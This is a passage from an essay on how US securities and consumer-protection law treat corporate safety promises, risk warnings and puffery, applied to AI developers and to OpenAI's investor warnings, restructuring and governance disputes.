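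Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker that the same court had let investors sue in 2014. Jinkosolar's prospectus described pollution equipment at its factories, environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and a record free of penalties as of a given date. An investor could reasonably conclude from those details that the factories' pollution was under control.

### A railway's safety statements

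In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Investors who had bought the railway's debt sued under Section 11 over seven safety statements in the offering documents. The Second Circuit ruled against them on all seven in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp* (2026).

The judges found four of the statements too general, including "Safety is a way of life at Norfolk Southern". The investors alleged that the company was making its operations less safe when it published this. The judges answered, quoting an earlier case, that a statement can be "knowingly and verifiably false" and still be too general to matter.

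The other three statements included specific facts, but the investors hadn't shown that those facts were false. Norfolk Southern said it displayed a safety slogan in its yards, offered hands-on and simulation training, and had a safety committee on its board. The complaint called the six-week training programme a "cram course", but the judges took this as confirmation that the programme existed.

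The court issued the decision as a summary order, so it sets no precedent, but its reasoning would be very useful to an AI developer. A developer could truthfully write that it tests every model and has a safety committee, even if the tests were poor and the committee rarely objected. Claiming that the tests had found no serious danger would be much riskier.

### Massey, Petrobras and Signet

Massey Energy, a coal company, pleaded guilty to criminal charges after two of its miners died in a fire in 2006. It then told investors that "safety first" was "not just a slogan" and that it was a leader in the industry. It also reported a falling rate of injuries that kept miners off work. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and that September Massey admitted that its injury rates had been too low:

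| Year | Rate first reported | Corrected rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 28% |
| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 31% |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 40% |

The rates are injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers a year.

Claims over false injury figures are an easy case. In 2012, the judge in the Southern District of West Virginia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* also allowed claims over the company's slogans, which is unusual. She reasoned that investors could compare the slogans with Massey's record, and that Massey had linked safety to its financial success, for example by writing that "a safe mine is a profitable mine". The case settled for $265 million, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a case page from Labaton, a law firm that worked on it.

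Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, promised in its ethics code to do business with "transparency and integrity" and to refuse bribes. Investors alleged that senior executives were meanwhile taking kickbacks from builders who overcharged the company. In *In re Petrobras Securities Litigation* (2015), Judge Rakoff accepted that some of the statements might be puffery on their own. But he reasoned that because Petrobras had allegedly made them "repeatedly in an effort to reassure the investing public", a reasonable investor could take them as describing the real state of the company.

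Petrobras later agreed to a $3 billion settlement, which the same judge approved in 2018 in *In re Petrobras Securities Litigation*. Little of that sum can be attributed to the ethics code, because investors also alleged that the bribes had made the company's accounts false.

The jeweller Signet told investors that it made employment decisions "solely" on merit and let employees report misconduct confidentially. Nearly 200 employees had given statements in a confidential arbitration, some of them alleging that managers demanded sex in return for promotion and punished women who complained. When the statements became public in 2017, Signet's shares fell 13% in a day. Its lawyers argued that the Cigna ruling protected everything in a code of conduct. McMahon (2019) disagreed in *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig*, because Signet had used its policies to reassure investors who knew about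 an accusation of discrimination, and because the alleged conduct directly contradicted specific statements in the code. But she had earlier dismissed claims over vaguer lines in the code about the importance of employees and customers' trust.

Papa John's, the pizza chain, faced similar allegations of harassment, but its code listed only principles such as "honesty, fairness, mutual respect". The judge dismissed the case, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Puffery in Papa John's Code of Ethics Cannot Support Securities Fraud Claims*.

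### Goldman Sachs and the price of a platitude

Goldman Sachs used to tell investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund had helped design it and was betting against it. Goldman paid $550 million to settle. Its shareholders also sued, claiming losses of over $13 billion.

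Goldman's puffery defence failed in 2012, when the trial judge, Paul Crotty, called its argument "Orwellian". Goldman then argued that its statements hadn't affected its share price. Investors who sue as a group under Rule 10b-5 usually need the court to presume that they relied on the defendant's statements, and a defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the statements had no effect on the price. Nobody thought Goldman's shares had risen because it praised its own ethics.

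The shareholders replied with a theory called inflation maintenance. Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Decertifies Investor Class in Long-Running Class Certification Dispute* (2023) explains that a false statement may harm investors by keeping a share price from falling. Suppose a bank's shares trade at $100 before and after it makes a statement about conflicts of interest, then drop to $87 when regulators expose a conflict. The shareholders would argue that the statement had kept the price $13 too high.

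That inference is reasonable if the bank had said, "We have no conflicts of interest in our mortgage deals," but much weaker if it had said only that clients come first. When regulators sue, investors learn about a named deal, a possible fine and a possible loss of customers, none of which a general statement about clients had denied.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. It said this kind of mismatch, between a generic statement and specific later news, was a reason for doubt. Crotty reconsidered and again let the shareholders sue as a group. The Second Circuit overruled him in August 2023 in *Ark. Tchr. Ret. Sys. v. Goldman Sachs Grp., Inc* (2023). According to the law firm Cooley's *Second Circuit Confirms That Corrective Disclosure Mismatch May Preclude Class Certification* (2023), the judges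 could not conclude that such generic statements had affected the share price when the later news was so specific. Faruqi & Faruqi's *Second Circuit Decertifies Class in Goldman, Ending 13-Year Saga* (2024) reports that the shareholders then dropped the case after 13 years.

The 2023 decision barred shareholders from suing Goldman as a class. Few shareholders lose enough to sue alone, so the effect was much the same as if the court had declared Goldman's statements puffery, which it did not do. The decision may matter less for founder letters, because most buyers who sue under Section 11 don't need the presumption of reliance that Goldman rebutted. They would still have to show that the statements were more than puffery.

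### What makes the difference

Investors tend to do better when a statement is specific, when the company repeated it, when executives knew a fact that contradicted it, or when the company made it to calm existing doubts. These factors don't count equally. Goldman, Norfolk Southern and Hewlett-Packard all won, even though Goldman had repeated its principles for years, Norfolk Southern's investors alleged that the company knew it was cutting back on safety, and Hewlett-Packard had been trying to restore its reputation after a 2006 scandal over spying on directors and journalists.

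Specific wording seems to matter most. A judge let investors sue Peabody Energy, another coal company, over statements about a particular mine fire but dismissed their other claims, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022). Vague statements can still be actionable when a company uses them to address a specific concern. In the Southern District of New York's *In re Banco Bradesco S.A. Securities Litigation* (2017), the judge allowed claims over what a Brazilian bank had told investors about its ethics code, but not over the code itself.

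The level of the court matters too. Appeals judges ruled for JPMorgan, Hewlett-Packard, Cigna and Norfolk Southern, while the rulings against Massey, Petrobras and Signet on their slogans and codes came from trial judges. Those trial judges were deciding only whether the cases could continue, so they assumed the investors' allegations were true. All three companies later settled, and no appeals court ruled on whether the slogans and codes were puffery. A founder's lawyer would worry about these rulings mostly because a case that is allowed to continue is expensive to settle.

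Judges have begun applying the same distinctions to claims about AI. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let investors sue GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, over statements in its IPO prospectus that it used AI in its logistics. Whether a company uses AI in its logistics is a question of fact, so the claim is much closer to Jinkosolar's statements about its environmental teams than to JPMorgan's statements about its integrity.

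### Grading five promises

One can apply these rulings to lines from the founder letters and from AI developers. Two of the lines below come from announcements made in 2023. Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety procedures fell behind its models, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it then had to research on controlling highly capable AI. Suppose that each line appeared in a prospectus, and grade it from 1, for unenforceable, to 5, for actionable if false:

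| Line | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil" (Google, 2004) | 1 | People disagree about what it means, so no evidence could settle it |
| "We don't build services to make money" (Facebook, 2012) | 2 | It describes a motive, and investors would have to show that Zuckerberg didn't believe it |
| "Temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) | 3 | It names an action, but the company judges when the condition is met |
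| "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for safety research (OpenAI, 2023) | 4 | Anyone with the records could check the amount, but the company had four years to provide it |
| "We do not accept payment" for search results (Google, 2004) | 5 | It states a present fact that a single contract could disprove |

The grades are a judgment about how a court would probably react, and the middle ones are the least certain. In 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's safety team never received its promised share of computing power. Even if true, this wouldn't be enough to win a securities case. Investors would need to show that when OpenAI made the pledge, it didn't intend to provide the computing power, or that it made the pledge misleading by leaving out a fact, such as an existing plan to use the machines for something else.

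Context could raise or lower a statement's score. Anthropic's statement would score a 4 if the company set out the tests that trigger a pause and repeated the promise to investors after a dangerous incident. It would score a 5 if the company said that its current models had passed those tests when they had failed. Google's motto would score above 1 if investors relied on the founders' narrow definition of it, which ruled out paid search results.

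### The loftier the promise, the less it binds

A company that promises to put humanity first faces less risk from a securities lawsuit than one that promises to run four named tests before each release. The puffery rule therefore gives lawyers a reason to replace useful promises with inspiring ones. It also protects some statements that don't deserve it. If Norfolk Southern's managers really were making the railway less safe while telling investors that safety was a way of life, the public probably gained nothing from protecting that claim.

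The claim that nobody relies on such words is also odd, because companies pay people to write them and repeat them for years. Founders presumably expect their letters to influence someone, but they may have employees or customers in mind, and only investors' reliance matters under securities law.

Supporters of the rule reply that it protects companies from being sued over their ideals. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting Goldman, welcomed the 2023 decision. Its *Second Circuit Adheres to Supreme Court Precedent in Prominent Securities Class-Action Appeal* (2023) says that "generic corporate statements of aspiration, commitment, or risk" should not support a fraud class action. Without the rule, shareholders could present almost any accident or crime at a company as fraud by quoting its code of ethics. Careful companies might then stop publishing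 their goals, and employees would lose statements they can hold against their managers, as Google's engineers did. The company, and so its current shareholders, would also pay most of any settlement or judgment, though those shareholders may have been deceived as well.

The reply works well for hopes, since a founder who writes that she wants to make the world safer shouldn't have to pay damages because it didn't become safer. It is less convincing when a company makes a general statement about the present that its managers know is false. The Massey judge's approach seems better there, because the judge considered whether the company gave investors a reason to take the slogan seriously. An honest company would risk little under that approach, although more weak lawsuits would survive long enough to be worth settling.

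### Consumers get a different test

Customers and state officials can challenge the same words under consumer-protection law, where a court decides whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer. In New York, a customer must show that the company's conduct was aimed at consumers, was materially misleading and caused an injury, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Second Circuit Weighs In on Best Coffee and Puffery*. Consumer law also excuses puffery, which the Second Circuit described as exaggeration in "broad, vague, and commendatory language". But a judge considers what would matter to someone choosing a product, and a parent may care about a safety claim that an investor would ignore. Nobody has to show that the claim affected a share price.

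The New Mexico jury that found 26 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading was applying a consumer law of this kind. The FTC can also act against deceptive claims without proving intent to deceive. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited testing in which the tool was 53% accurate on general text, and its order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

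## When a risk warning protects the company and when it misleads

A company whose forecast is too specific to count as puffery can still protect itself by printing specific warnings beside it, because an investor who has read why a forecast may fail can't easily claim to have been misled when it does. This defence covers only statements about the future. If a company warns that something may happen when it already has, the warning itself may be false.

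### Warnings that offset a forecast

Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a company can defend a forecast that proved wrong by pointing to the warnings it gave alongside it. One of the best-known cases concerns Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In 1988 Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to buy and finish the building, and told buyers they believed the casino would earn enough to repay the debt. It opened in 1990 and was in bankruptcy proceedings the following year. In 1993 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the bondholders' suit because the prospectus had warned that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and faced stiff competition. The judges added that a blanket statement about risk would not have been enough, because the warnings had to address the forecast itself.

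*Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, explains that to defend a forward-looking statement, a company generally needs to have included sufficient cautionary language and not intended to deceive, though the exact standard varies between appeals courts. Both private and public companies can use this defence.

Suppose an AI developer forecasts in its prospectus that its next model will go on sale in the spring, and warns that safety tests could delay it by several months. If the tests later cause a delay, the warning protects the developer from most complaints about the forecast. It would not protect the developer if the model had already failed the tests when the prospectus was published. In a 1996 case, a New York judge compared that kind of warning to telling a hiker to watch for a ditch when the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

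### The 1995 safe harbour excludes first offerings

In 1995 Congress put a stronger version of the defence into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Rosen (2007) explains in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that a forward-looking statement qualifies for this "safe harbour" if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautionary language, if it is immaterial, or if investors fail to prove that the company actually knew it was false.

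Read literally, the first route protects even a forecast that the company knows is false, if the warnings are good enough. Several appeals courts have read it that way, and critics call it a licence to defraud. Other judges have limited that protection by demanding better warnings. In 2010 the Second Circuit found American Express's warning about its risky bonds too vague to count as meaningful. American Express still won, because investors hadn't shown that it knew its forecast was false.

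The U.S. Code excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering" from its safe harbor for forward-looking statements, so a company selling shares for the first time can't use it. The company must instead rely on the bespeaks caution doctrine and on Rule 175, an older SEC rule that protects forecasts in filed documents if the company had a reasonable basis for them and acted in good faith. Neither protects a forecast the company knew was false.

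Because the safe harbour excludes IPOs, companies going public publish very few forecasts. Rose, a law professor who urged the SEC to review the safe harbour, wrote that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in IPOs. An AI developer's lawyers will readily let it warn that a delay could reduce revenue, but they will be nervous about an estimate of how much, which is the most useful part of the warning. Once the company is listed, it can publish that estimate in its regular reports with the statute's protection, but the first investors will already have bought.

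### Google's data flaw

In March 2018, during the uproar over Cambridge Analytica, Google's staff found a flaw in Google+, the company's social network. For three years, the flaw had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could only estimate that the flaw had exposed hundreds of thousands of users.

According to the shareholders who later sued, Google's legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosing the problem would immediately attract regulators' attention. The staff wrote that disclosure "almost guarantees" that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. The shareholders alleged that Pichai approved a plan to conceal the problem.

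Google's parent, Alphabet, warned in its annual report for 2017 that concerns about privacy could damage its reputation and results. In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018, Alphabet referred readers to those warnings and said there had been "no material changes to our risk factors". *The Wall Street Journal* exposed a privacy flaw at Google in October, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 each over three days.

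The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, revived it in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*. Judge Ikuta (2021) wrote that a warning about what "could" or "may" occur can mislead investors when the company knows it has already occurred. Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the flaw before either report came out. Ikuta replied that fixing the software did not undo the consequences of exposing users' data for three years, because Google's business depended on trust. The memo had also described other weaknesses.

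Small differences in wording decided which claims survived. Ikuta upheld the dismissal of claims over two earnings calls in which Alphabet's head of investor relations had referred listeners to the same risk factors but hadn't said that nothing had changed. She also rejected claims over executives' general praise for Google's privacy work as puffery.

Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a company's risk factors must mention risks that have already materialized, or only future ones. The court declined to hear the case in 2022. Two years later Alphabet agreed to pay shareholders $350 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

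### Facebook's hypothetical misuse of data

Facebook warned in its February 2017 annual report that failing to prevent improper access to users' data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data", which could harm its business. According to its shareholders, a Facebook executive had told Cambridge Analytica more than a year earlier that the firm was breaking Facebook's rules by using improperly obtained data.

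In *In re Facebook Securities Litigation* (2023), a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to let the shareholders sue over this warning. The majority held that Facebook had presented the risk as "purely hypothetical" when that exact risk had already materialized. It didn't matter whether Facebook yet knew of any damage to its reputation or business.

Facebook had admitted in the same section that hacking and phishing "have occurred on our systems in the past". The majority thought this admission was too different from what Cambridge Analytica had done for the statutory safe harbour to cover the warnings. They contrasted Facebook with Twitter, which had won a similar case in 2022. Twitter had told investors that work on an advertising product would take several quarters and was "not there yet", so the safe harbour protected its forecast even though it hadn't disclosed the effect of a software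 bug.

Judge Bumatay dissented. In his reading, Facebook had warned that improper access could harm its business but had never claimed that none had occurred. Nobody alleged that Facebook knew of any such harm in February 2017, and *The Guardian* had already reported much of the story in 2015. His reading fits the risk factor's heading well, but it fits the sentence about "loss or misuse" less well because Facebook described the misuse itself as something that could happen.

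The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. The question, according to Dorsey's *Supreme Court Update* (2024), was whether a company must disclose that a risk has materialized even if the past event poses no known threat to the business. The justices appeared sharply split at the hearing, according to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS allows shareholder lawsuit against Facebook to go forward*. About two weeks later, on November 22, 2024, they dismissed the appeal in one sentence, without giving reasons (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024). So the Ninth Circuit's rule still applies in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

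Back in the trial court, Facebook argued that accusing it of deceiving the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers" made no sense. Judge Davila rejected this in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), because the purpose of these filings is to inform the market. He let the claim over the risk factors continue, but only for Cambridge Analytica's original misuse of the data. It is awkward for any company to ask judges to overlook false risk factors, because companies also ask judges to assume that investors read those warnings when they help the defence.

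The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Facebook in the Supreme Court, makes a better objection in its note *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024). It argues that the Ninth Circuit's rule will make companies disclose immaterial past incidents, and that investors will struggle to find the information they need. An AI developer that listed every postponed update could easily bury the one delay that mattered. The rule doesn't require such a list, because investors can sue only over material facts. But lawyers can't be sure in advance what a judge will consider material, so they will probably include too much.

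### How other courts would treat the same sentence

In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. It reasoned that risk factors warn about future harm and generally would not mislead investors about the present. The opinion was unpublished, so it doesn't bind later Sixth Circuit panels, and Judge Ikuta declined to follow it.

The Third Circuit took a middle position in a 2017 case against Globus Medical, a maker of spinal implants. Globus had dropped a distributor and then warned investors that losing distributors could reduce its sales. The court ruled that the warning wasn't misleading, because the risk it described was a fall in sales and the investors who sued hadn't shown that sales were already falling when Globus published it. Judge Bumatay read Facebook's warning in much the same way.

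Suppose an AI developer held back a finished model for four months because of safety concerns. It now tells investors, "We may delay a model, which could reduce our revenue." The three approaches would probably lead to these results:

| Court | If the delay had no known effect on revenue | If the delay had already cost $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit | Not misleading | Not misleading |
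| Third Circuit | Not misleading | Misleading |
| Ninth Circuit | Misleading, if the delay was material | Misleading |

### Sincere opinions and silence

The developer might instead write, "We believe that safety delays will not significantly affect our results." The Supreme Court considered statements like this in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

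The court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out material facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer or if it knows the government disagrees. The company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion.

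Even if the AI developer's executives sincerely believe that delays will be cheap, investors would have a good argument if the finance staff had estimated a $300 million loss and the prospectus omitted the estimate. They could make a similar argument if nobody had estimated the cost.

The developer could also say nothing about delays. In *Macquarie* (2024), investors sued the owner of a fuel-storage business for not telling them that a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might reduce demand for its tanks. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if SEC rules required the company to speak. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In the court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if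 he says nothing.

Leaving out a risk is much riskier in a prospectus. Under Section 11, buyers can sue over a missing material fact if the rules required the company to state it, and *Macquarie* did not change that right. Item 105 requires the company to discuss material risks, and another SEC rule, Item 303, requires it to describe known trends and uncertainties likely to affect its results. A developer that knows its safety tests regularly delay its main products would struggle to argue that neither rule applied.

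### Two descriptions of the same delay

Suppose the developer finished a model in March 2026 and held it back until July because tests showed that it could help people attack computer networks. It estimates that this cost $300 million in sales. In October, when it files its prospectus, it is holding back a second model. It could describe the risk in either of these ways:

- Misleading: "We may delay the release of a model if we identify safety concerns. Any such delay could reduce our revenue."
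- Sound: "In 2026 we delayed a model for four months because of safety concerns, which we estimate reduced our revenue by $300 million. We are now holding back a second model and have not decided when to release it. We may delay others, and longer delays could cost more."

Each sentence in the first version is literally true, but a reader would probably conclude that the developer had never delayed a model for safety, or at least wasn't doing so now. The second version follows the example of Tesla, which had acknowledged that it was already having the kind of production problems it warned about. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Tesla a few months before the Alphabet decision.

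After the Alphabet decision, lawyers suggested an easier solution in Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures*. They advised companies to consider a disclaimer that describing a risk does not mean it hasn't already materialized. A judge might give it some weight, but investors learn almost nothing from it because it applies equally to every risk in the prospectus. Even Facebook's much more specific admission about hacking didn't protect the company. The lawyers also gave sounder advice, warning companies not to report "no material changes" to their risks when one of those risks has materialized.

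That advice applies to the developer after it goes public. If its first safety delay comes six months after the offering, that doesn't make the prospectus false, but the developer shouldn't repeat the old warning unchanged in its next quarterly report.

Investors would find it easier to sue over a misleading warning in a founders' letter than Alphabet's and Facebook's shareholders did over their companies' risk warnings. Those shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company misled investors intentionally or recklessly. If the letter is part of a registration statement, investors can sue under Section 11, which doesn't require proof of intent.

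### What the warning doesn't cover

A company that gave a sound warning has a fair excuse when investors complain about the cost. Investors who read that safety delays had cost $300 million, and might cost more, took that risk knowingly. If a developer writes that its models could cause serious harm and then releases one that does, it may have a good defence against its shareholders, but the people injured never bought shares or agreed to the risk. Their lawyers could cite the prospectus as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

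The law can treat shareholders and users differently, as the Google+ settlements show. Shareholders received $350 million because Alphabet had concealed the flaw from them. Users, whose private data Google had exposed, received $7.5 million in a separate class action. Shareholders could show a measurable fall in the share price, while most users couldn't prove that anyone had misused their data. In Facebook's case, the FTC used other laws to impose the $5 billion penalty for deceiving users.

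These rulings can make a developer more honest about its past delays, but they don't require it to delay a dangerous model. A developer that releases every model on schedule, regardless of test results, can truthfully tell investors that it has never delayed one for safety.

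## OpenAI's warnings to its investors, from 2019 to its planned listing

OpenAI warned its investors more bluntly than any founder letter did, and it required them to sign the warning. It raised its money privately, so the warning appeared in contracts rather than a prospectus.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that limited investors' returns.

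### How the cap worked

When OpenAI (2019) announced the company, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples because they would take less risk.

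The cap became looser before it disappeared. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article on OpenAI's structure, a rule change would have raised the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 600-fold after ten years.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI at least settled who would decide such conflicts, while Zuckerberg's letter gave no rule for them.

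### A warning that investors signed

Every investor and employee agreed in writing that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a published set of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This notice appeared in a large purple box at the front of the paperwork. In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, a later company in the same group, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

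Bezos, Page and Zuckerberg had all told shareholders that they would profit if they were patient. OpenAI explicitly warned investors that they might have to forgo profit. An investor who later sued over a costly safety decision would have had to explain why they had signed an agreement accepting that risk.

Still, most of this only gave OpenAI permission to put its mission first. It could hold back a model or withhold payouts, but it didn't promise to do either in any particular case. It also reserved the right to change its structure "as the world changes", so careful readers could tell in 2019 that the profit cap might not last.

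Employees received a version of the same notice. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covered interests tied to employment at OpenAI, had the mission language on its first page but not the sentence about donations. Members needed the company's consent to sell, and those who left would lose their units unless they signed a general release of legal claims within 60 days. An employee who wanted to hold the company to its warning could therefore lose money by falling out with it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers also barred departing staff from criticising it. Altman then said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the restrictions.

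OpenAI's warning to think of an investment as a donation did not keep investors away. They have put more than $180 billion into the company, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

### The board removes Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid and that it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat or vote. Reuters reported that some investors were exploring a lawsuit, but they had signed away most of their grounds for one.

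The employees had more power. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In their letter, they complained that directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The directors may well have been right under the agreements those employees had signed. Altman returned on November 22, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

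The dismissal was a poor test of whether OpenAI would put safety before profit, because a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It did show that the nonprofit's control depended on whether the staff would work for the people it chose. Google employees had threatened to leave to hold the company to its motto, while OpenAI's employees used the same threat against the board responsible for the mission.

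### What investors gained in 2025

Investors soon attached conditions to new money. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese company SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. These terms meant that OpenAI, which had warned investors that the mission might cost them money, could lose funding by keeping the structure that protected the mission.

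OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in late 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes sharp public criticism and calls for the attorneys general of Delaware and California to step in. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

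OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025, and the for-profit business became a PBC:

| | Capped-profit company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' return | Capped | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares at conversion, and possibly more later |
| Control | Nonprofit's board | Board that the nonprofit appoints |
| Safety decisions | Mission before profit | Mission only |
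| Other decisions | Mission before profit | Directors balance mission, shareholders and others affected |

Microsoft received about 27% of the shares. Fortune (2025) reported that it also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Other investors got shares without a cap on returns. As shareholders of a PBC, they can also sue, if they hold enough stock, over how directors balance the interests, but they still can't appoint directors.

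### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's strictest commitment is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The rule is in the charter, under the terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025).

A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can order OpenAI to hold back a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives its information. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law would not otherwise require.

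The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the PBC's mission or to give up its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto.

The agreement expressly covers halting a release, but it doesn't mention halting training or withdrawing a model from customers. The committee oversees "model development" and can require "mitigation measures", so it could probably demand a training pause, but OpenAI's lawyers would have grounds to contest it.

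Putting the mission first also doesn't always favour caution. In June 2026 Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). A director who agreed could vote to release a risky model for the sake of the mission, without considering shareholders.

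Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, had objected to an earlier version of the plan because directors of a PBC would no longer have to put the mission ahead of investors. The safety rule resolves that objection only for safety decisions. OpenAI's directors now have the ordinary PBC duty when they decide on pricing, advertising or whom to sell to. In its November 2025 update, the campaign proposed five indicators for judging over the following year whether OpenAI took the new structure seriously.

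The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did once dismiss the chief executive, though it had to take him back within a week. The overlap between the boards supports Weissman's doubt. OpenAI had a year to ensure that just two of the nonprofit's directors did not also sit on the PBC's board, so the rest can sit on both and supervise themselves.

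### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He sued as a donor, so OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to the warnings its investors had signed.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether he was right. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that this disposed of both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to PBS. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Later that month, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts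 remain about antitrust claims*, reported that his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase over antitrust claims.

The attorneys general are best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission because they have specific terms to enforce, while Musk had to argue about what the founders had meant a decade earlier.

### Whether the warning failed or OpenAI renegotiated it

A critic can say that the warning lasted only until OpenAI needed a lot of money. OpenAI told investors to think of themselves as donors, then removed the limit on their returns when they asked. Someone who bought at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would need it to reach about $8.5 trillion, ignoring dilution, to make ten times the investment. Caps on returns that large would limit payouts only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, but they were designed for that case, and the nonprofit would then have owned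 most of the gains. The nonprofit now owns a minority of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that it broke no promise to investors, who ended up better off. It had said in 2019 that its structure might change, and it made the change openly, while two attorneys general reviewed it on the public's behalf. One of them, Jennings, hired an investment bank to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal. Google withdrew its weapons pledge far more easily, by publishing a blog post.

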